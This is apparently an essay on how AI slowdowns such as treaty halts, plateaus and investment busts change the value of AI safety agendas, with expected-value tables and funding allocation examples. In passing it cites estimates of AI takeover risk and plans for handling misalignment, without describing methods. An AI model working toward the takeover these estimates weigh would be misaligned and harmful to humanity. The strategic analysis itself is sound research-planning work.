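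A slowdown that comes late enough reduces the number of generations a method must survive. Suppose superintelligence is three generations away and companies pause after the next two. A method developed on the newest models during the pause has to survive only one more generation, and it has a 75% chance of doing so. During a halt on training, a method has to work only on existing models, but this advantage ends when training resumes.

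If chips and algorithms keep improving during a halt, the first model afterwards might be three ordinary generations ahead of the last one before it. A method would have to carry over to only one new model, but the chance that it still works would probably be closer to 42% than 75%. The chance could be even lower, because nobody could have repaired the method along the way.

The calculation assumes that every method is equally fragile. If instead half of all methods never break and the other half have a 50% chance of breaking in each generation, the average chance of breaking in the first generation is still 25%, but 56% of methods now survive three generations. Testing also becomes more useful, because a method that survives one new generation has a two-thirds chance of being the durable kind. A complete halt would prevent that test, which is a good reason to allow a few larger training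 runs for safety research. Irving expects AI to change in kind once it becomes more capable than its human supervisors, so even a method that passes every test might fail later.

A change of technology threatens the value of safety research more than another generation of the same technology does. Someone who had spent the 1980s making expert systems safe would have had little to offer the people who later built neural networks. A plateau makes such a change more likely, because companies would be looking for a new approach. A short bust might only delay the next few generations of today's models, but a winter of ten years or more would give other approaches time to overtake them, as neural networks eventually overtook expert systems.

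### How much each agenda would gain

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each agenda gains from a slowdown, relative to what it would achieve without one. They are based on a halt of ten years or more and on the more modest effects estimated earlier for the other slowdowns.

| Agenda | Coordinated halt | Brake or pacing | Plateau | Bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Large | Small | Medium | Medium, if funding survives |
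| Theoretical alignment | Large | Medium | Medium | Small to medium |
| Interpretability | Large | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Methods tested on current models | Medium | Medium | Small | Small |
| Verification technology | Large, if ready early | Medium | Small | Small |
| Human intelligence enhancement | Large, if the halt lasts for decades | None | Almost none | Almost none |

**Agent foundations** mainly needs a few people working for a long time, so a few months of company pacing would make little difference. Resolution started a team for it in 2026. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists five researchers working on how minds form concepts, trust between agents and better foundations for game theory. None of this depends much on how today's models work, so the results could still apply if the technology changes. But Gillen thinks this research, like most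 AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority.

A plateau would give these researchers more time and probably leave their funding mostly intact. A bust could give them even more time but put their salaries at risk. Abram Demski, a member of the new team, worked on MIRI's agent foundations team until MIRI closed it in 2024. Even during a boom, he was out of a job for over a month without having secured a grant, as he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. Under a treaty, officials might decide that the research ban covers this work, because a good theory of minds might also help people build more capable ones.

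**Theoretical alignment** at Resolution is broader and more expensive. Irving's organisation combines researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute with Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, and hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It aims to prove what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method makes the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low, given enough training time and data. Mathematicians have proved such results for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution therefore plans to make assumptions about training, prove that a method is safe under them, and then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

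Another part of Resolution's programme, singular learning theory, studies how a network's behaviour develops during training. Developers might use it to decide when to intervene, while research on scalable oversight would help them decide what behaviour to aim for. Resolution wants these specialists in one organisation because separate groups that exchanged ideas every six months would have time for only a few exchanges before superintelligence.

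This agenda can benefit from even one extra year, since its researchers expect AI to do much of the work. Today's models are already very good at proving theorems, so a halt on new models wouldn't be a disaster for it. People would still have to choose the definitions, and Resolution describes this as possibly the hardest part of mathematics. A bust would be worse for this agenda than for agent foundations in one respect, because this agenda needs money for large amounts of computing power as well as salaries.

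The cause of a slowdown also affects whether anyone would use the results. Irving told Reed that during a temporary pause, companies could perhaps use safer algorithms that are 2 to 10 times slower. A company in a race would probably refuse, and a plateau or a bust wouldn't end the race. Under a treaty, governments could require all companies to use the slower algorithms. Irving also values proofs that a method cannot work, because they could persuade governments to extend a pause or companies to abandon an unsafe approach.

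**Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside AI models. Belrose is optimistic about it because researchers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Scher and colleagues reply that most of what happens inside neural networks is still effectively opaque. Understanding a network takes time, and companies keep replacing their networks with new ones.

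A halt would let researchers work on the same models for years. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more computing power than the draft treaty would allow for new ones, and many of them were free to download. A bust would also leave these models available, and cheaper chips would make experiments on them more affordable. A plateau would help as long as companies kept the same basic design. If they replaced it, researchers might have to redo much of their work. Company pacing would mainly help teams inside the companies, since outsiders can't examine the internals of an unreleased model.

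**Safety methods tested on current models** gain most from the first months of a slowdown. Six weeks may be enough to fix a known fault, and a pause inside a company gives its staff time with the newest model before anyone uses it widely. In a long halt, this work would still protect people who use existing models, but researchers would run out of easy improvements, and their fixes might fail when development restarted. During a plateau, companies competing for customers would have a reason to make their models more reliable, so donations would add less. In a bust, companies short of money might cut their safety teams.

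**Verification technology** is unusual because it can make a slowdown happen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to build AI chips with controls that could stop a government from secretly violating a treaty. They think adding controls to existing chips could take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, a treaty would depend on inspectors at data centres and on cruder methods, such as connecting chips with slow cables so they can run models but not train them. Like research for use after an accident, this work is therefore worth most if it is ready beforehand.

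*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open questions in AI governance, including which computers governments would need to monitor during a halt, and how. Many of the answers would also help a single government enforce its own limits. A plateau or a bust would give researchers time to work on these questions, but politicians might lose interest in them. A bust could also make chips harder to track, if bankrupt companies sold them to many small buyers. Even good monitoring tools can go out of date as algorithms improve, and a completely new kind of AI might not need specialised chips.

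**Human intelligence enhancement** depends on a treaty more than any other research on the list does. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people somewhat more capable than Einstein might recognize when their own ideas were wrong without needing a disaster to show them. But they would still need years or decades to solve alignment, so the plan can't succeed during a race. If reprogenetics takes at least 35 to 50 years, a plateau and a bust together would almost certainly be too short, as would a ten-year halt.

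This agenda would be just as valuable if AI technology changed, and the draft treaty would still allow specialised AI for medicine and biology, which could speed up the research. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy argued that people working on mind uploading, a related plan to run human minds on computers, should build the research field now if a pause will be short or fragile, but can build it after the pause starts if the pause will last indefinitely. The same is true of genetic research, although even an early start helps only if the halt lasts for decades.

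### Why MIRI stopped funding agent foundations

MIRI wants a very long halt, yet it gave up one of the agendas that such a halt would help most. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI described itself as relatively more hopeful that governments would stop frontier AI "for a very long time". Two months later, it announced that its agent foundations team would leave. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that its work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways.

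In the comments on MIRI's June newsletter (2024), a reader asked why MIRI wouldn't support the research people would need to do during a pause. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though the employee was glad the work existed. MIRI was still open to alignment projects that would be valuable only in a pause. So its leaders doubted that agent foundations would succeed even with more time.

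Soares and Yudkowsky think that people should find ways to become smarter before they attempt technical alignment. On that view, today's researchers could spend a twenty-year halt on agent foundations and still fail. *We're Not Ready* is less pessimistic about people's abilities but also says that even decades might not be enough, because nobody can predict when the necessary breakthroughs will come.

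MIRI's decision is only moderate evidence against the agenda. The official reason was a lack of time, and a halt would provide more time. The doubts about the research itself come from one employee's comment. Others who know the work well disagree. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, another employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become foundational to discussions of agency. Resolution has since hired several of the team's former members.

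Still, the doubts greatly affect the calculation. In the earlier example, a slowdown raised the chance of a finished theory by 10 percentage points, which gave agent foundations a leverage of 6. If a slowdown raised that chance by only 1 point, the leverage would fall to 0.6. Work on current models was worth 1 with a slowdown and 2 without one, so agent foundations would be the worse choice in both cases, even for someone certain that a long halt was coming.

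## How to divide effort between agendas across all the scenarios

A funder dividing money among several agendas has to compare them across all the scenarios. The earlier comparison between agent foundations and work on current models covered only two, a long slowdown and no slowdown. The same formula applies with more scenarios, but a different agenda may rank highest.

### An example with five scenarios

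This example uses invented numbers. The last three columns show how much good a unit of effort does in each scenario, and the bottom row is the expected value.

| Scenario | Probability | Work on current models | Alignment theory | Verification technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 60% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Company or national brake | 15% | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| International halt | 8% | 2 | 8 | 6 |
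| Plateau | 7% | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Bust | 10% | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | | **3.72** | **2.01** | **1.08** |

For alignment theory, the sum is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.08 × 8 + 0.07 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.01

Work on current models is worth much more overall, and 85% of its value comes from the first two scenarios. Theory gets 78% of its value from a halt, a plateau or a bust, although these have a combined probability of only 25%.

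Doubling the chances of those three scenarios leaves a 35% chance of no slowdown. Theory then rises to 3.45 and overtakes work on current models, which falls to 3.29. The two are equal when the three scenarios have a combined probability of about 48%. That is high but not absurd, since the earlier estimate for a plateau, a bust or both was 28%, while this table uses 17%.

The cause of a slowdown can matter as much as its probability. If a halt were impossible and its 8% in the original table went to the bust instead, the total chance of a slowdown would still be 40%. Theory would fall only to 1.77, because theorists gain time either way, but verification would fall to 0.60, because a bust produces no treaty to verify.

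Verification's score also leaves out its potential to make a halt more likely, which is one of its main benefits. Suppose a unit of effort raises the chance of a halt by 0.2 percentage points, and a halt raises the chance of survival by 50 points. That adds 0.1 points to the chance of survival, or one unit of good in the earlier examples. Verification would then score 2.08, just above theory. Nobody knows the real effect on the chance of a halt, so verification's place in the ranking is very uncertain.

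### Why the top agenda shouldn't get everything

Choosing the agenda with the highest score makes sense for a single unit of effort, but it is usually a mistake for a large budget, because later units of effort on the same agenda tend to achieve less.

Suppose the table gives the value of the first unit of effort in each agenda, and that the second unit is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. A funder with ten units should give each one to the agenda where it adds the most. The first goes to current models (3.72), the second to theory (2.01), and the third to current models again (1.86). Verification gets the fifth (1.08). The final split is six units for current models, three for theory and one for verification. This split is worth 13.9, compared with 10.9 for putting all ten units into current models.

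With the doubled probabilities, the best split is four, four and two. Theory now has the highest score, but only a fifth of the budget has moved away from current models. A funder who is unsure about the probabilities therefore loses much less by splitting the budget than by putting it all into the wrong agenda.

How much to diversify depends on how quickly returns fall. If each unit were worth 95% of the one before, even the tenth unit of work on current models would be worth 2.34, more than the first unit of theory, so all ten should go to current models. In small agendas, returns may instead rise at first. One engineer might make no progress on a chip monitor that needs a team of ten, so the funder should pay for the whole team or not fund the project.

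### Forethought's estimates by date

Few people have tried to estimate real payoffs like these. In a January 2026 note, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimated how valuable the future would be without an AI takeover, since that determines how much a reduction in takeover risk is worth. Their estimate is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the ones before it went well:

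- No group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources.
- The world avoids other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and great-power wars.
- Enough power belongs to people whose values are good, or would become good if they thought carefully.
- Those people don't lock in their views too early or fail to reach good compromises with others.

For 2027, Taylor's estimates are 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. The full results are:

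| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's figures are much lower mainly because he gives only a 14% to 20% chance that people with good enough values will hold enough power. But only the ratios matter for choosing between dates. Taylor thinks the future is worth 29% more if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill thinks it is worth 54% more. So for someone who could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, working on the 2027 scenario is better only if they could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

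The year 2027 does worse than 2035 mainly because AI might advance so quickly that a few people could seize power, and 2045 does worse mainly because China is more likely to lead by then. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would narrow 2035's advantage over 2045 from 93% to about 75%, but 2035 would still come first.

Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover has the most leverage if AI research is fully automated in two to ten years. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should focus on scenarios at the early end of that range, when skilled people are scarcer than money. Funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because they would have time to build organisations and might be able to fund research by large numbers of AIs that people can control. Work to improve the future in other ways has the most leverage if automation takes more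 than ten years, since a takeover is then less likely to ruin the results.

The authors warn that they could easily have got a different answer on another day or with a slightly different model. They had expected longer timelines to lead to a better future, but became unsure once they considered China's growing influence. Their ratios are therefore weak evidence for choosing 2035 over 2027, but they show that a fall in takeover risk is worth more in some scenarios than in others.

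### The same year can arrive in different ways

MacAskill and Taylor distinguish their scenarios by date, regardless of its cause. Their 2035 scenario allows for a brief AI winter or slower progress, but they make no separate estimate for a treaty. The next table changes some of Taylor's assumptions for 2035 to show how much this matters. "Dominates" means that a country gains enough power to overrule everyone else. The first row is Taylor's own, and the other three are invented. All four use Taylor's 50% chance that Chinese dominance would leave a tiny group in control.

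| Why AI arrives in 2035 | The US dominates | China dominates | Chance that US dominance leaves a tiny group in control | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's estimate | 55% | 30% | 10% | 0.27 |
| A treaty ends as planned | 45% | 15% | 10% | 0.30 |
| A treaty collapses | 55% | 30% | 22% | 0.25 |
| Progress reached a plateau | 45% | 40% | 10% | 0.26 |

A treaty that ends as planned might leave inspectors in both the United States and China, making either country less likely to dominate. A treaty that collapses could release years of accumulated chips at once, and the risk inside the United States might then be as high as Taylor thinks it would be in 2027. A plateau gives China time to build its own chip industry without a treaty restraining it.

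Forethought expects AI to advance more slowly after a late start, partly because if improvements are hard to find, they will delay the start and slow the progress after it. This reasoning applies if a plateau caused the delay, but not if a treaty did, because the delay would then be political. A treaty would also preserve today's kind of AI, which the note suggests may be unusually safe because models learn a lot about human values from human text.

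The value of the future varies by only about a fifth across the table, but the value of research can vary much more. In the five-scenario example, a unit of verification work is worth 6 in a halt and 0 in a plateau, so an average for 2035 would be wrong in both cases.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by political will instead. Plan A has enough support for a slowdown of about ten years, Plan B for one to three years and Plan C for two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company gets a little computing power for safety, and under Plan E hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk. Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, and thinks most effort should go to Plans C and D. These categories are closer to what a funder needs, because a ten-year slowdown and a two-month one call for different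 research. But political will doesn't predict a plateau or a bust, either of which could give researchers extra years even if no government wanted to slow down.

### The case for preparing for short timelines

If advanced AI arrives in 2027, almost everyone who can make it safer is already working on the problem. If development slows down, governments and thousands of new researchers may join them, which would make each person's contribution matter less. People can also plan better for the near future, because they know which companies lead, how their models work and which officials are in office.

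Expecting AI too early is also an easier mistake to correct than expecting it too late. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or thirteen, and 100 researchers work on safety. If they all prepare for the early date and it passes, they have spent 300 person-years on it and still have 1,000 left for the later one. If they all prepare for the later date and AI arrives in three years, they have no time left to change plans.

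*Timelines to what?* turns this into a calculation. It starts from when the most important decisions about AI will be made, since these may come years before or after the technology. The first row of percentages comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the plans above. The post multiplies each percentage by an estimate of leverage and scales the results to add up to 100%.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
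|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of important decisions | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Share after adjusting for leverage | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

The post applies this to someone who could start a policy job in 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree first. The degree would add 40% to the value of each later year of work until 2036. If only the importance of decisions counts, the degree is slightly better, with 63 points (1.4 × 45) against 60 for starting immediately. Adjusting for leverage makes it clearly worse, with about 60 points against 87.

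The leverage figures are the least certain inputs. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the author concedes they may be completely wrong. If early work had 1.5 times the leverage instead of 3 times, and late work had two-thirds instead of one-third, the share before 2029 would fall from 44% to 24%.

*Timelines to what?* also argues that long-term research is at a disadvantage because more people will be working on the problem later, and because today's researchers have to guess what AI will look like by then. A master's degree is more flexible, because its holder can work on whatever turns out to matter.

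The payoffs in a table like the five-scenario one should already account for how many other people will work on the problem, so multiplying them by three for short timelines would count the same advantage twice.

### The case for starting slow work now

Preparing for the early date first and the later one afterwards fails for research with many steps that must happen in order. If AI arrives in thirteen years, an agenda that needs twelve years of serial time will finish in time if it starts now. If researchers wait three years to see whether the early date passes, it will finish two years too late, however many of them join. An eight-year agenda could start after the same wait and still finish in time.

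Researchers have disagreed about this since long before today's AI boom. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the work done, so an extra unit is worth less when people will do more work in total. The value of a unit aimed at early AI, divided by the value of a unit aimed at late AI, is then

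(p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. Subscript 1 means early AI and 2 means late AI. The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work on early AI therefore looked about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though early AI seemed much less likely.

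In a different model, research attracts more researchers, and the field keeps growing from its current size. The value of work on each case then depends on the probability of that case and how much work people have already done on it. The median estimates were 0.22 and 3, which multiply to 0.66, so work on late AI was about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The individual guesses also varied so much that combining the lowest ones in the first model gives 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153.

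A slowdown can also reduce the value of research done now, because more work will be done before advanced AI arrives. Suppose it arrives in three years without a slowdown and in thirteen with one, and the effort on a problem grows by 20% a year. That rate is within the 10% to 25% a year that Forethought reports for past growth of the effective altruism community, from which many safety researchers come. The total work done would be 3.6 times this year's after three years and about 48 times after thirteen. An extra unit of ordinary research now would therefore be worth about a thirteenth as much with the slowdown as without it. But if that effort went into training people who later trained others, it could be worth about the same in both cases.

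In an earlier essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord reached a similar conclusion. Research on a specific problem might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, because people may be working on the wrong risk or the wrong solution, or may later have better tools. Work that helps a field grow or choose a better direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. Ord made an exception for research with many stages that must be completed in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper. But he was less certain of this than of the rest, and at the time he expected most of the risk to be decades away.

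Ord has since become more favourable to slow projects than many of his colleagues. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range of three to 100 years. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once they account for the chance that AI arrives first. Critics reply that most people should still prepare for short timelines, because such work usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work for long timelines is less likely to help if AI comes soon. Another objection is that very short timelines are a reason to spend more on delaying AI and less on any kind of alignment research.

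The case for focusing on short timelines is a convincing reason to postpone research that people could do equally well in 2029. It is a much weaker reason to postpone the first steps of a long agenda, because adding staff later can't speed them up. Even for those steps, it may be enough for a few people to start now.

### One person's work and the whole field's

Individual researchers don't need to divide their time in the same proportions as the field. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord thinks every plausible date should have somebody preparing for it, but that individuals should specialise. A town near a volcano needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts this year and earthworks in case it erupts in ten, but different people can work on each.

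To see how much specialising can help, suppose a mathematician is twice as productive as average at theory and half as productive at work on current models. With the scores from the first table, the mathematician's time is worth 4.02 on theory and 1.86 on current models. The time of an engineer with the opposite skills is worth 1.0 on theory and 7.44 on current models. If each works only on their stronger subject, their combined work is worth 11.5, compared with 7.2 if both divide their time equally between the two subjects.

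People also need to know what others are doing. Suppose other funders already support six units of work on current models, one of theory and none of verification. If returns fall as before, the next unit would be worth 0.53 on current models, about 1.0 on theory and 1.08 on verification. Verification, which has the lowest score in the table, is now the best choice for the next funder. But if ten funders notice this at once and don't talk to each other, verification will end up with too much money.

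Some people avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AI made their work obsolete. Wiblin reports that Ord considers this a mistake. A five-year project with ten times the impact of the alternatives could still be the best choice even if the risk of finishing too late cut its expected value by a fifth, or by half. The same reasoning supports a slow agenda only if its impact would be large enough to make up for its low chance of paying off. A 50-year project that pays off only if there is a long halt, which has a 2% chance of happening, loses about 98% of its expected value, so it would have to be 50 times as good as the alternative.

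### When scenarios arrive together

The five-scenario table lists a plateau and a bust as separate scenarios, but one often causes the other. Suppose that 3 of the plateau's 7 percentage points and 3 of the bust's 10 are the same futures, in which both happen. The table then needs a new row for the combined scenario, with a probability of 3%, and the chance of no slowdown rises from 60% to 63%. If a unit of theory is worth 7 when both happen, its expected value falls from 2.01 to 1.91. The unit would have to be worth 10.5 in the combined scenario to make up for the lower total chance of a slowdown. That is possible if theorists gain many more years, but they would also have trouble funding their salaries.

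An agenda can lose its funding in the scenarios where it is worth most. Theory's payoff of 5 in a bust depends on theorists keeping their jobs. If their funding fell by two-thirds and their output fell with it, the payoff would be about 1.7, and theory's expected value would drop from 2.01 to 1.68. Forethought points out that shares in leading AI companies are a better investment for short timelines than for long ones, because they could crash in an AI winter. A donor who wants to support theory after a bust should therefore sell some AI shares beforehand and hold safer assets, such as government bonds. A donor who mainly supports work on current models has less reason to do this.

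### Keeping a small team as an option

Option value is the value of keeping other choices open. It may justify funding a small team in a field where research is slow, even if the team is unlikely to finish anything without a slowdown, because the field could then expand quickly if a slowdown begins. The team's members know which ideas have failed, and they can train newcomers and judge whom to hire.

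Suppose an agenda needs seven years of work at full speed, and a slowdown gives researchers eight. A field that has to start from nothing takes three years to recruit and train people, so it would need ten years and finish too late. An existing team could reach full speed in one year and finish just in time. Keeping the team is worthwhile if

chance of a long enough slowdown × value of finishing in time > cost of the team

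If finishing would be worth 20 units of good, and the same money would produce 0.9 units elsewhere, the chance has to be above 4.5% for the funding to be worthwhile. The numbers are invented, but this threshold is well below the 29% that agent foundations needed in the first break-even calculation. A funder who thinks a long slowdown is fairly unlikely could reasonably reject a large programme and still pay for a small one.

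By the same calculation, the option is worthless if the slowdown lasts 20 years, because a field could start from nothing and still finish, or if it lasts five, because neither team would finish. The existing team matters only for slowdowns of about eight to ten years, or for longer ones that people can't count on to last. MIRI's former agent foundations team is a partial example. Resolution hired several of its members, which kept some of their experience in the field, though nobody had planned this. If they had spent the two years in between in unrelated jobs, Resolution might have had to start almost from the beginning.

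A small team should spend part of its time making expansion easier, for instance by writing down open problems precisely and recording why earlier attempts failed. These records would also help AI systems continue the work if no slowdown came.

### When to move people and money

A funder should decide in advance which events would change the split, because people easily explain away bad news about a favourite agenda. The next table applies four situations to the five-scenario example, with ten units to divide and the same diminishing returns. The changes in probability are invented, except the one for OpenAI's revenue, which follows the earlier assumption that flat revenue is four times as likely if a bust is coming.

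| Sign | Change in the scenarios | Current models | Theory | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| The United States and China begin to negotiate a limit on AI training | Halt rises from 8% to 30%, no slowdown falls to 38% | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI's revenue stays near $50 billion until mid-2027 | Bust rises from 10% to 31%, the rest shrink in proportion | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| AI takes over most AI research and no slowdown has begun | Every kind of slowdown becomes half as likely | 7 | 2 | 1 |

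If Epoch AI's capability index rose by less than 7 points in a year, that would also strengthen the case for theory. It wouldn't strengthen the case for verification, and might weaken it if politicians lost interest in a treaty.

Even dramatic news moves only one or two of every ten units of effort away from an agenda, so a funder doesn't need to respond to every headline. A theorist who switches to testing models may also need six months to become useful and could lose touch with the old problem. New grants and new graduates are much easier to redirect than established teams, which should move only if the change that prompted the move is likely to last longer than the retraining.

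Some research has to expand before there are signs that it will be needed. Controls for AI chips take years to build, so if funders wait for negotiations to begin before expanding verification research, negotiators may have to settle for whatever inspectors can already check.
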